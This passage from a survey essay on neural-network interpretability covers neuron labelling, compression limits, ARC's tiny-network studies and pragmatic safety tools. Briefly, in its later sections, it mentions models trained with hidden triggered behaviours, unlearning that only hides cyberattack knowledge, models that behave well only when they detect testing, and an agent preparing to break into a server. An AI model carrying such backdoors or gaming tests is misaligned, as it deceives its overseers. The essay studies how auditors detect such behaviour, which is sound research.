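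That interpretation is correct only if some later neuron uses the combination. Cammarata now reports that none does, and explains the connections as ordinary generalization and composition. Cammarata also knows of no second published circuit with the required structure. The neuron for cats and cars has a simpler explanation too. Cammarata found that it responds to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

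Researchers originally found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data, and reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smallest versions should have mixed unrelated concepts the most if a shortage of neurons caused the mixing, but their neurons instead covered broader concepts. For example, a small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars.

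This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1, but weaker evidence about language models, which have to store far more than the categories of an image collection.

Neurons in other image models may also be less tidy. *DUNE* (2026), which uses a method for separating the concepts in a neuron, reports that some neurons in the image model DINOv2 had a single concept and others split into as many as eight parts. The parts can have separate effects. In one test, suppressing the parts related to laptops removed the laptop from a description of a photograph but kept the man and the couch. Cammarata could reply that the parts of a neuron may be related offshoots, which a count of parts does not reveal.

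### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Anthropic's study from the same year scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did.

Cammarata tentatively estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a more recent open model, roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

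The word "pole" needs some explanation. In many recent language models, each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, called the gate and the up value:

activation = f(gate) × up

The function f maps negative values to near zero and leaves large positive values almost unchanged. So when the gate is large and positive, the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on the up value. Cammarata counts these two directions as separate poles.

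Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. If 90 percent of poles had one main job, and a neuron's two poles were independent, both poles would have one main job in only 81 percent of neurons. Even those neurons could have two different jobs, one for each pole.

As Cammarata acknowledges, the estimate also depends on how weak an activation still counts and how closely related two things must be to count as one. For example, one neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. In the samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but those samples were small and the figure covers only strong activations.

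Poor tools can also make neurons seem less readable than they are. The Titanic neuron seemed to respond to several unrelated things because the tool used only the text before each activation. In many of those activations, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat".

The rise from 1.7 to 90 percent does not measure how much more readable networks have become, because the models, the tools and the definition of success all changed between 2023 and 2026. Applying the new audit to the old model would be a fairer comparison.

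### Removing the weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study by Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and colleagues (2026), gives more precise measurements for the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model is a mixture of experts, so its MLP layers contain many small MLPs, called experts. A router selects a few of them for each token, and a shared expert is always on.

The researchers first asked how many neurons the model needs at a time. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the selected experts to zero on each run, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9 percent. This suggests that people can often ignore weak activations, which are the hardest to describe. It doesn't mean that most neurons are useless, because different neurons are strongly active on different tokens.

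The average rise in error does not show which tokens are affected. If the error doubled on about 3 percent of typical tokens and did not change on the rest, the average would rise by about as much. A monitoring system that ignored weak activations could then miss something important on those few tokens.

The figure also comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), researchers who post as inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models. They allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in error and calculated how many neurons each model had to keep. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold. The other families of dense models, which have no separate experts, followed the same pattern:

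| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Nobody can read 286,000 labels for every word, even if the labels are good. Supporters can answer that a person rarely needs to explain everything about a prediction, and that a particular behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons.

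As inneratom-ai also point out, the Goodfire test removed no neurons from the shared expert. Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts, about 7.8 percent, or about 18 percent of all active neurons once the shared expert is counted. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12 percent was enough to stay within the same limit.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends only legal text to one expert, every neuron in that expert will seem to be about law, even if it would respond to many other things. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on what the token is. Cammarata found dense and mixture-of-experts models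 roughly similar, which is some evidence that routing is not the main explanation.

### What a neuron's description can predict

Tigges and colleagues also investigated whether each neuron has only a few roles. For many examples, they traced which earlier neurons activated a given neuron and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped similar examples into modes. Most neurons had only one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. This method can recognise a single role behind inputs that look unrelated, but some neurons still had several roles. For example, one neuron for Colorado had a rare mode for tornadoes. Rare modes are a safety concern because a dangerous tendency might show up only in unusual situations.

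AI agents then experimented with the neurons and described them in ordinary language. To test a description, the researchers had another model, the judge, use it to predict the neuron's behaviour.

The judge could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy, so the descriptions contain information about what activates the neurons. But random text is an easy comparison. A random passage is unlikely to mention Colorado, so even the vague description "places in the American West" would help the judge do well. Testing the judge on passages about Utah or Wyoming would show whether the description is precise.

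A harder test required the judge to simulate how strongly a neuron fires on each token. The researchers removed the neuron, measured the damage to the model's predictions, and replaced its strong activations with the simulated ones. This undid 73 percent of the damage that the best possible simulation could undo. For example, if removing a neuron caused 10 units of damage and the best possible simulation could undo 8, the judge's simulation would undo about 5.8.

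Simulation comes closer than detection to showing that a description could replace a neuron, but it tests only one neuron at a time, mainly where that neuron is strongly active. Replacing all the neurons with their descriptions would cause errors to build up from layer to layer, as they did in Anthropic's replacement model.

In the last test, a model used the descriptions to write new text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive because it means the descriptions did more than summarise known examples. They identify something that strongly activates a neuron, but they may omit its other triggers.

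### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers outside Goodfire had published evidence before Cammarata's essay. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, reported that circuits made of neurons can be as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on sentences in which the verb must agree with the subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is".

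The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributes to this preference and kept the most important ones. They set all the others to their average activations and measured how much of the preference remained:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything averaged) / (complete model − everything averaged)

Suppose "are" scores 5 points more than "is" in the complete model, 1 point more when everything is averaged, and 4.6 points more with the circuit alone. Faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. The opposite test averages the circuit and keeps everything else, which should remove almost all of the preference if the circuit is good. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests.

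Earlier studies had found neurons much worse than features, partly because they used the output of the MLP, after its second matrix has combined the neurons. The coordinates there can be as arbitrary as in the bakery example. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that matrix, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's contribution closed most of the remaining gap.

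They also repeated Anthropic's test of whether a model identifies a state before naming its capital. In Llama, small groups of neurons represented steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. Anthropic had needed a replacement model to find the equivalent steps in Haiku.

A small circuit can still be hard to read, because 200 neurons could have 200 obscure roles. The neuron circuits have also not been tested with the kind of search for harmful combinations that defeated Bushnaq and colleagues' six-part explanation of "The princess lost".

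### One "John" for two questions

In November 2026, Anthropic published research that challenges the company's 2023 statement. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream, whereas most earlier descriptions covered what makes it fire.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two questions on unrelated topics and makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. One question is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, and the other is about the author of the fourth Gospel, John. The neuron looks polysemantic if we consider only the topics of the questions. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention the name.

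An MLP neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the stream, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap read such lists with the J-lens, which Anthropic had introduced earlier in the year. The J-lens uses Jacobians, which are tables showing how much each output of a calculation changes when its inputs change very slightly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens averages these tables over many tokens. This produces one matrix per layer, which helps translate the numbers in the stream into concepts. The average can be misleading because some tokens contribute a lot of noise. An improved version works mostly by discarding groups of tokens that give poor readings.

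In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1 percent of the time. This is strong evidence against the idea that a neuron's output is usually an arbitrary bundle. But a neuron can still have more than one trigger. To predict when the "John" neuron will fire, for example, someone would have to know about both the software and the Bible.

Shone and Dunlap also addressed the objection that each layer might use its own code, which would make a description from one layer useless in the next. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

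Facts were more complicated because the researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get one wrong, so no single neuron stored it. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could read how the model recalls it, even though deleting it would require many changes.

### Neurons as detectors and controls

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety. An AI agent or a simple search program picked neurons whose descriptions matched a subject, without using labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages. Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still. Smith and colleagues found the same when they compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes.

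The researchers steered a model by adding a neuron's list of numbers to the residual stream. This worked about as well as methods that require training, so someone who has no labelled examples, or wants to test a new idea quickly, might start with neurons.

They also compared the neurons of models before and after extra training that had given them hidden behaviours. In some models a particular trigger set off the behaviour, while in others training on a narrow task had made the model behave badly more generally. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. In the tests at the Alan Turing Institute, by contrast, Astra never identified the keyword that made a model produce gibberish. But the comparison requires an earlier version of the model without the behaviour, which might not exist if the model learned to deceive people during its original training.

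Another experiment examined "unlearning", extra training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how. A test of the model's answers alone could easily have missed this.

### Which text to test on

Any description of a neuron depends on the text that people use to study it. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) illustrates this with a programming instruction, the "for" loop. A neuron that responds to many loops might be detecting loops, the word "for", or computer code in general. The paper therefore specifies additional test inputs in advance, including code where the word appears in another role and ordinary code that shows how active the neuron normally is.

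*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post by testingthewaters (2026) on the forum LessWrong, makes a more general version of this objection. Developers want interpretability to warn them about behaviour they have not seen, so success on familiar text is not enough. The post asks what text Goodfire used and proposes harder material, such as meaningless strings of words, patterns a model has to learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to get around its safeguards. It also proposes that an explanation should help predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone.

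Goodfire has a partial answer, because a model used its descriptions to write new text that activated neurons unusually strongly. But that text was designed to fit the descriptions, and someone trying to get around safeguards would look for text the descriptions do not cover.

### Knowing the parts and knowing the computation

Several researchers think that even accurate descriptions of neurons would leave most of the problem unsolved. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, wrote that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work inside. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the outlook for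 interpretability.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be roughly right, because they refer to different things. Someone can know the main job of nearly every neuron without knowing how the neurons jointly produce a plan or a lie. A model with a million neurons has about 500 billion possible pairs, not counting larger groups. Most pairs probably do not matter, but you cannot tell which ones do from the labels on individual neurons.

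Cammarata accepts part of this criticism, acknowledging that the essay's good news is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. But Cammarata argues that having meaningful parts from the start would make the remaining work more like ordinary science. AI agents could follow connections between neurons, propose many explanations and test them on the original model. This could save time, since Gao and colleagues needed about a day for each small circuit they examined by hand. So far, though, Goodfire's agents have only shown that they can describe individual neurons, which is much easier than explaining how a whole model makes decisions.

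Attention is a further gap, because it has no neurons of this kind. A neuron can show that a token's stream contains a concept, but not why an attention head copied that concept from one earlier word rather than another. Arora and colleagues treated attention patterns as fixed when they estimated the contributions of neurons, much as Anthropic had done in its attribution graphs. They checked the resulting circuits in the original model, so the neurons they found do affect its answers, but their method does not explain why the model attends to some words and not others. Bushnaq and colleagues split attention layers into meaningful parts, but only in a very small model.

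## The case that no much simpler form exists

Even if every neuron in a large language model had an accurate label, a person following a single prediction could have to read hundreds of thousands of labels. Some writers think better tools cannot make the explanation much shorter, because anything that contains as much knowledge as a language model has to be complicated. If they are right, replacing the matrices with another form would make the model only somewhat easier to understand.

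### Three premises

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made this case in 2023, in reply to people who blamed "giant inscrutable matrices" for the trouble. The first premise is that general intelligence probably requires a huge number of simple, uniform, connected units, an approach called connectionism. Smart animals became smart by growing more neurons, even when a larger head made childbirth dangerous. Engineers spent many years designing specialised systems to translate languages and classify images, and neural networks overtook those systems in a few years. 1a3orn did not call this proof, but asked what someone with a different theory would predict.

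The second premise is that matrices are the most readable connectionist systems we know how to build. The neurons in a brain fire at different times, and measuring the strength of even one connection could take a huge amount of work. A file of matrices can be copied, and its calculations happen in a fixed order.

The third premise is that the difficulty comes from what the model has learned about, which is the wide range of real and imagined things that people write about. 1a3orn predicted with high confidence that any machine learning model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 would be hard to interpret at first, whatever it was made of.

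The first premise is weaker than it looks. One reader replied that evolution and training both work through small changes. Tegmark and Omohundro noted that connected units suit that kind of search better than programs do. The history therefore shows which intelligent systems are easy to find, but not what form they could take once found.

The second premise compares matrices only with brains and brain-like hardware. Matrices also vary in readability, since those in weight-sparse networks are easier to read than those in dense ones. The third premise matters most, because it would apply to programs and labelled parts as much as to matrices.

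### A chatbot made of commented code

Some readers thought the argument contradicted itself. Interpretability research tries to turn a network into a higher-level description, and they reasoned that if it succeeds, the result is a program, so a readable form exists. They compared neurons to transistors, because a computer is also made of many simple connected units, but people can read the software that runs on it.

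1a3orn answered that a form can exist without anyone being able to find it directly. For example, a network whose neurons set negative numbers to zero can be converted into an exactly equivalent decision tree, a long series of yes-or-no questions, but searching for that tree without the network could take longer than the sun will last. This is a good objection to skipping neural networks altogether, but not to training a network first and extracting a program from it. The tree can also be so large that the matrices would be easier to work with, even though each question in it is simple.

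Others suggested dividing the system into a world model, which would predict what will happen, and a value function, which would score how desirable each outcome is. Both might be unreadable inside, but people would at least know where to look for the system's goals. 1a3orn supported such efforts but expected limits on how far anyone could separate the parts of an intelligent system.

A third reply was a thought experiment in which a huge team of skilled programmers writes a neatly commented chatbot in Python. It would contain a chess engine, an algebra package, a procedure for checking whether two words rhyme, and a giant list of facts. If someone changed "penguins live in Antarctica" to "penguins live in Canada", penguins would start appearing in the chatbot's poems about Canada and disappear from its poems about Antarctica.

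This description is coherent, and AI agents can now write many of the separate procedures. But nobody knows how long the code would have to be for skills that have no known algorithm, such as deciding what makes a poem about Canada good.

### What the labels do

Before neural networks dominated AI, many researchers worked with logic or with diagrams of probable causes, which have a reputation for being easy to read. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that this reputation is undeserved. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had already questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not.

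Wentworth's example is a textbook diagram with five items. The season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of these can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The calculations do not use these words, so the same mathematics could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects productivity. If random strings replaced the words, a reader would have to work out what each item stands for, as with an unlabelled neuron. A label can also mislead, because someone who sees "sprinkler" may assume that the item really tracks sprinklers. Steerling's named concepts carry the same risk.

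Someone replying to Wentworth accepted the point about labels but thought the title went too far, because the number of unlabelled parts also matters. A method that needs 5 parts to solve a problem is plainly easier to read than one that needs 5,000, but if the two need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is readable in practice.

Today's diagrams are small because people design them by hand. A diagram that covered as much as a language model does would probably need billions of parts, which a computer would have to find in data and leave unlabelled. Wentworth's argument therefore rules out a change of notation as a solution, but not a form with far fewer parts. Whether such a form exists depends on how much a model's knowledge can be condensed.

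### Building with the stones that were lying around

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, gave a more radical reason for doubt in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), arguing that training mostly finds computations that happen to give the right results and have no simpler explanation. He calls such computations irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn their outcome is to run every step.

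The evidence comes from systems much simpler than neural networks. In one experiment, each cell in a grid is black or white, and one of two fixed rules determines its colour from nearby cells in the row above. The choice of rule at each position acts as a weight. Training aims to make a pattern that starts from a single black cell survive for exactly 50 rows. The training program switches the rule at one random position, keeps the change unless the result gets worse, and repeats. It succeeds easily, but most of the solutions look like a tangle with no identifiable mechanism. Wolfram compares them to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around, where nobody can explain the pattern except by pointing to the stones.

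Wolfram concludes that developers who insist on an understandable system prevent it from using irreducible computation, and probably also give up the successes of modern machine learning.

However, Wolfram points out that a person can solve the 50-row problem simply, by putting the second rule at one well-chosen position. The training program normally misses this solution. So the experiment shows that training can produce a complicated answer to a problem that has a simple one. This is a reason to doubt that networks are easy to read, but it doesn't show that their abilities need complicated machinery.

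A tangled picture also doesn't prove that a computation is irreducible. The weights of networks trained on clock arithmetic look random too, but researchers worked out the method the networks use. According to a summary by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, some of these networks use a familiar "Clock" algorithm, and others use a less intuitive but comprehensible one that researchers named "Pizza". Others use more complex procedures, so the evidence is mixed. Wolfram himself says that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that people can describe briefly. The circuits that researchers have found in language models may be such pockets. If so, the disagreement is over how much of a model's behaviour they cover, which drawings of small grids cannot show.

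### Would an explained model be an expert system?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, offers what is meant to be a proof. It runs as follows:

1. Assume that someone can fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system, a program of if-then rules of the kind that was popular in the 1980s.
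4. Experience has shown that expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything the model can do.
6. This contradicts the assumption.

The argument fails because "expert system" means any possible set of readable rules in the third step, but in the fourth it means only the systems people actually built by interviewing experts and typing in what they said. Those systems were weak, but this doesn't show that every possible set of readable rules would be. In 1960, the same reasoning would have led to the false conclusion that no program could ever beat the world chess champion, because all existing chess programs played badly.

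The argument also cannot establish that rules leave out exactly the valuable part of what a model can do. At most, it shows that no set of rules covers everything.

Cheng adds that language is made of separate symbols while a network works with continuous quantities, so putting the network's knowledge into words is like copying an oil painting in mosaic tiles. But a language model is a digital program whose weights have limited precision, and measurements of how much the weights store suggest that extra precision adds little.

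Cheng also cites a more useful theorem from another paper, which measures simplicity by length. It shows that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must be wrong on some inputs. Short explanations could still be useful, since the errors might fall on inputs nobody cares about.

### From bits to pages

One can estimate the length from how much information a network's weights can hold. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this by training small transformers on random strings of tokens. These strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them.

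Suppose a string has 10 tokens, each chosen from 1,024 possible tokens. Each token takes 10 bits to specify, so the string contains 100 bits of information. If the trained model predicts the string well enough that only 30 more bits are needed to specify it, the model has memorised the other 70. The researchers added up these amounts over all the strings and gave the models more and more strings until the total levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per weight. When they stored each weight with 32 bits instead of 16, the average rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the 16 extra bits held nothing the model had learned.

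At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold 28.8 billion bits. Converting this into reading time takes some assumptions:

- Ordinary English carries about 1 bit of information per letter or space, a common estimate. It is so low because readers can guess much of what comes next.
- A page has 500 words of 6 characters each, counting the space, and therefore holds about 3,000 bits.
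- A person reads 250 words a minute, or one page in two minutes, for 2,000 hours a year.

The contents would then fill 9.6 million pages, which would take 320,000 hours, or 160 working years, to read.

Other experiments have given figures lower than 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 from a similar experiment with a different set-up, and earlier work with invented facts gave about 2.

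| Bits per weight | Pages for 8 billion weights | Working years of reading |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 9.6 million | 160 |
| 2 | 5.3 million | 89 |
| 0.8 | 2.1 million | 36 |

These figures are upper limits, because the experiments measured the most information that training could store in the weights. A model trained on real text may have learned less. However, an account written for people could be longer than these limits, because it would also need definitions and examples. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in networks with at most about 7 million weights, so applying their result to 8 billion weights is a considerable extrapolation.

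The calculation gives some support to both sides. A typical file uses 16 bits for each weight, so the most efficient rewrite of everything the model could have learned might be less than a quarter as long as the file, which would not make it much simpler. But 160 people could read 9.6 million pages in a year, and AI systems could read them much faster. Working out how statements on different pages affect each other would be harder than reading them.

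### Facts and procedures

Some pages would also be much harder to understand than others. A statement that a certain university opened in 1911 is easy to read and has few consequences for the rest of the text. Millions of such pages would be no harder to understand than a large encyclopaedia, which nobody has to read from beginning to end. A procedure for judging whether an argument is convincing might take fewer pages but affect nearly everything the model writes.

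Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that facts and procedures differ in how far developers can compress them. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits to specify, and a model cannot derive those bits by reasoning. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 open models on them, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models did not score measurably higher than older ones of the same size.

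For general skills, by contrast, Li cites an estimate that the ability developers can fit into a given number of weights doubles about every three and a half months, so that a model with 7 billion weights in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on common tests. By the calculation above, the ceiling for those skills has fallen from 84 million pages to 8.4 million in three years. The older model therefore used far more weights than its skills required, and nobody knows how many more can be removed. But a model with fewer weights is not necessarily easier to read, and may be harder if each weight does more.

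If facts take up much of a model, developers could store them somewhere else. Researchers at Cornell University did this in 2025 with limited memory language models, which look up facts in an external database as they generate text. During training, the retrieved facts don't count towards the model's error, so training does little to make the model memorise them. People can read, correct or delete entries in the database, as in the penguin example. Engram, a design that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2026, gives a transformer a very large table and uses the last few tokens to choose an entry. However, its entries are lists of numbers set by training, which people can't read as they can the entries in the Cornell database.

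Such designs make the imaginary chatbot's giant list of facts look feasible. But they leave the procedures in the matrices, and nobody has measured how many pages the procedures would fill without the facts.

### What superposition can and cannot save

Some mathematical limits apply to procedures. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied how small a network can be if it has to compute many features at once. In their main example, each output feature is active when two particular input features are both active. A feature for riverbanks, for instance, might require both "bank" and "river".

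If x and y are each 0 or 1, a single neuron can check whether both are 1 by calculating x + y − 1 and setting negative results to zero. To compute many such outputs with fewer neurons, a network can give each output a small group of neurons and let the groups overlap. The overlaps add noise, which later steps average out and remove. Adler and Shavit report that a later study found the same technique in small networks that had learned it through ordinary training.

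A network can store m features in superposition with as few as about log m neurons, but it needs at least about √(m log m) to compute m new features. For a million features, ignoring constant factors, this is roughly 20 neurons for storage and 4,500 for computation. A network with a separate neuron for every feature would need a million.

A second limit, on the length of the description, follows from counting. A million input features form about 500 billion possible pairs, so picking one pair takes about 39 bits. Specifying a million outputs, each with its own arbitrary pair, therefore takes about 39 million bits. This holds for any network or program that could compute every such set of outputs, because different sets need different descriptions. Allowing some errors does not change the overall conclusion.

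The same function can be written as a plain list, with lines such as "output 7: inputs 12 and 30,518". Numbering an input takes 20 bits, so each line needs 40 bits and the whole list needs 40 million. This readable list is almost as short as the shortest possible description. Superposition greatly reduces the number of neurons in this example but barely shortens the description. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to unpack a network into separate features, though it suggests the result will be long.

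The limit holds for almost all functions of this kind, because almost all of them pair their inputs arbitrarily. If instead output 1 combined inputs 1 and 2, output 2 combined inputs 2 and 3, and so on, one sentence would describe all million outputs. Language has many regularities, so its features are presumably not arbitrary combinations, but nobody knows how regular they are. Adler and Shavit also note that their sharpest results assume very few active features and outputs in a fixed order. Trained networks may not come close to the limits. The toy networks in *Compressed Computation* (2025) did not, because the experiment restricted their number of neurons but allowed plenty of weights.

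### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

If a trained network has a simpler description, proofs about the network should need fewer steps. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on one-layer transformers that pick out the largest number in a list. Each proof was meant to show that a network is right on at least a certain share of all possible lists.

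The obvious proof is to run the network on every list. For lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, this takes about 16.8 million runs, and each additional number multiplies the total by 64. Someone who knows how the network works can skip most of these runs. For example, if attention always favours larger numbers, one argument can cover many lists at once.

Gross and colleagues wrote proofs that relied on different amounts of understanding, and found that more understanding allowed shorter proofs. The proofs also tested the explanations more strictly than asking whether a label sounds right, because an explanation that matched the network poorly led to a weaker guarantee.

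The main obstacle was what the researchers call structureless errors. An explanation might approximate a matrix with a simple pattern, leaving small errors that follow no rule. These errors may hardly matter in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine, and the worst-case error grows with each step of the calculation. The researchers could not shorten one major part of the proof much, even in a network with a single layer and no MLP. They suggested estimating what typically happens instead of proving guarantees about the worst case.

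### A network with 432 weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on estimates of this kind. In January 2026 it published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. The largest network its researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights but did not succeed.

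ARC's demanding standard requires an explanation to use the network's weights to estimate accurately how often it is right, without running it on examples. To count as full understanding, the explanation must also leave few coincidences unexplained. ARC measures coincidences in bits, with one bit for a fact that was as likely to be false as true. The unexplained total should be no greater than the number of bits of selection that training needed to find the network.

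The smallest network that ARC discusses has 10 weights. It reads two numbers and picks the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller one. The researchers used what they learned from it to write a perfect version by hand. In that version, after both numbers have arrived, one neuron holds the second number minus the first, the other holds the first minus the second, and each sets negative results to zero. For 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, and the score for the second position is the reverse, so the network correctly picks the first position, which holds 3. In the trained version, two pairs of quantities that should be equal differ by about 1 part in 2,000, so it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 attempts, when the two numbers are very close. The explanation involves about 40 bits of coincidence, and the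 researchers think training plausibly needed about as many.

This analysis separately checks each region of inputs where the network behaves linearly. The number of regions grows exponentially with list length, so the method is hopeless for the 432-weight network, which takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 percent of the time.

The researchers worked out what 5 of that network's 16 neurons do. One tracks the largest number before the latest one. Others use the largest number with one position left out, which helps identify the second-largest. In the list 4, 9, 7, leaving out the 9 lowers the maximum to 7, while leaving out either of the others changes nothing, so 9 is the largest and 7 the second-largest. Most of the other 11 neurons have too many connections to separate in this way. Readers of the post have since described more of the network, including a spiral pattern that encodes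 positions, but as of that discussion they had not yet turned this into the estimate that ARC wants.

This is the best evidence that trained networks can be hard to explain even when they are tiny. The task involves only ten numbers, so it is hard to attribute the difficulty to the complexity of the world, as 1a3orn would under the third premise. Much simpler solutions also exist. A programmer could solve the task perfectly in a line or two of Python, and ARC's researchers wrote by hand a 22-neuron network that is right 99 percent of the time. As in Wolfram's grids, the complication came from training. For a task like this, replacing the network would be better than explaining it, but nobody can yet write a replacement for a language model.

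### Explanations that people may not be able to read

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, disagrees with Wolfram about what is possible in principle. *Returning to ARC* (2026) sets out two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Mathematicians and physicists have repeatedly found surprising patterns, and in nearly every case they eventually understood them well enough to derive roughly what the experiments showed. Nobody can yet do this for a language model. The only way to find out how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem is to run it and count. Christiano thinks language models very likely differ from other computations only in being more complex.

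The second bet is that finding an explanation for a phenomenon is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so a search like the one that trains a network could also find an explanation of the network. Christiano thinks this is less than 50 percent likely to be true, and he gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary.

In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), ARC researchers estimated the average output of untrained networks, whose weights are random, without running them. For wide networks, this was more accurate than running them on sampled inputs and averaging the outputs, given the same amount of computation. ARC has announced a public contest to improve the method, with at least $100,000 in prizes. Random weights are easier to handle than trained ones because their statistics are known in advance.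 Training gives the weights a structure that the method would have to account for, and ARC is still working on that. One idea is to look for a compressed description of the trained weights, which again raises the question of how short such a description can be.

*Competing with sampling* (2025) describes ARC's goal as an explanation that an algorithm can use to estimate what a network will do. ARC could fully achieve this goal with an explanation as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people.

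## The case for partial tools instead of full understanding

A company that has to decide next week whether to release a model needs answers to narrower questions than how the whole model works, such as whether the model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested, or whether an agent is preparing to break into a server. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic once hoped to answer such questions by explaining models completely. Both now concentrate on tools for answering particular questions, which leave most of the model unexplained.

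### Two changes of direction

DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team was disappointed with the progress of more ambitious work, both its own and other people's. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, large models reasoning at length and acting as agents in complicated environments. More capable models had also made it possible to study problems that used to be hypothetical. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda in 2025, wrote that Nanda's once most ambitious vision for the field was "probably dead".

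Nanda and colleagues now recommend building a project around a proxy task. Researchers can measure their progress on such a task using today's models, and success would count as real progress towards safety. In one such task, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and others who don't know the goal try to find it. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as questioning the model or reading what it writes. It came to this approach partly through its work on sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 making more accurate without knowing how accurate they had to be. The team does not claim that complete reverse-engineering is impossible, and its members disagree about how much effort basic science deserves.

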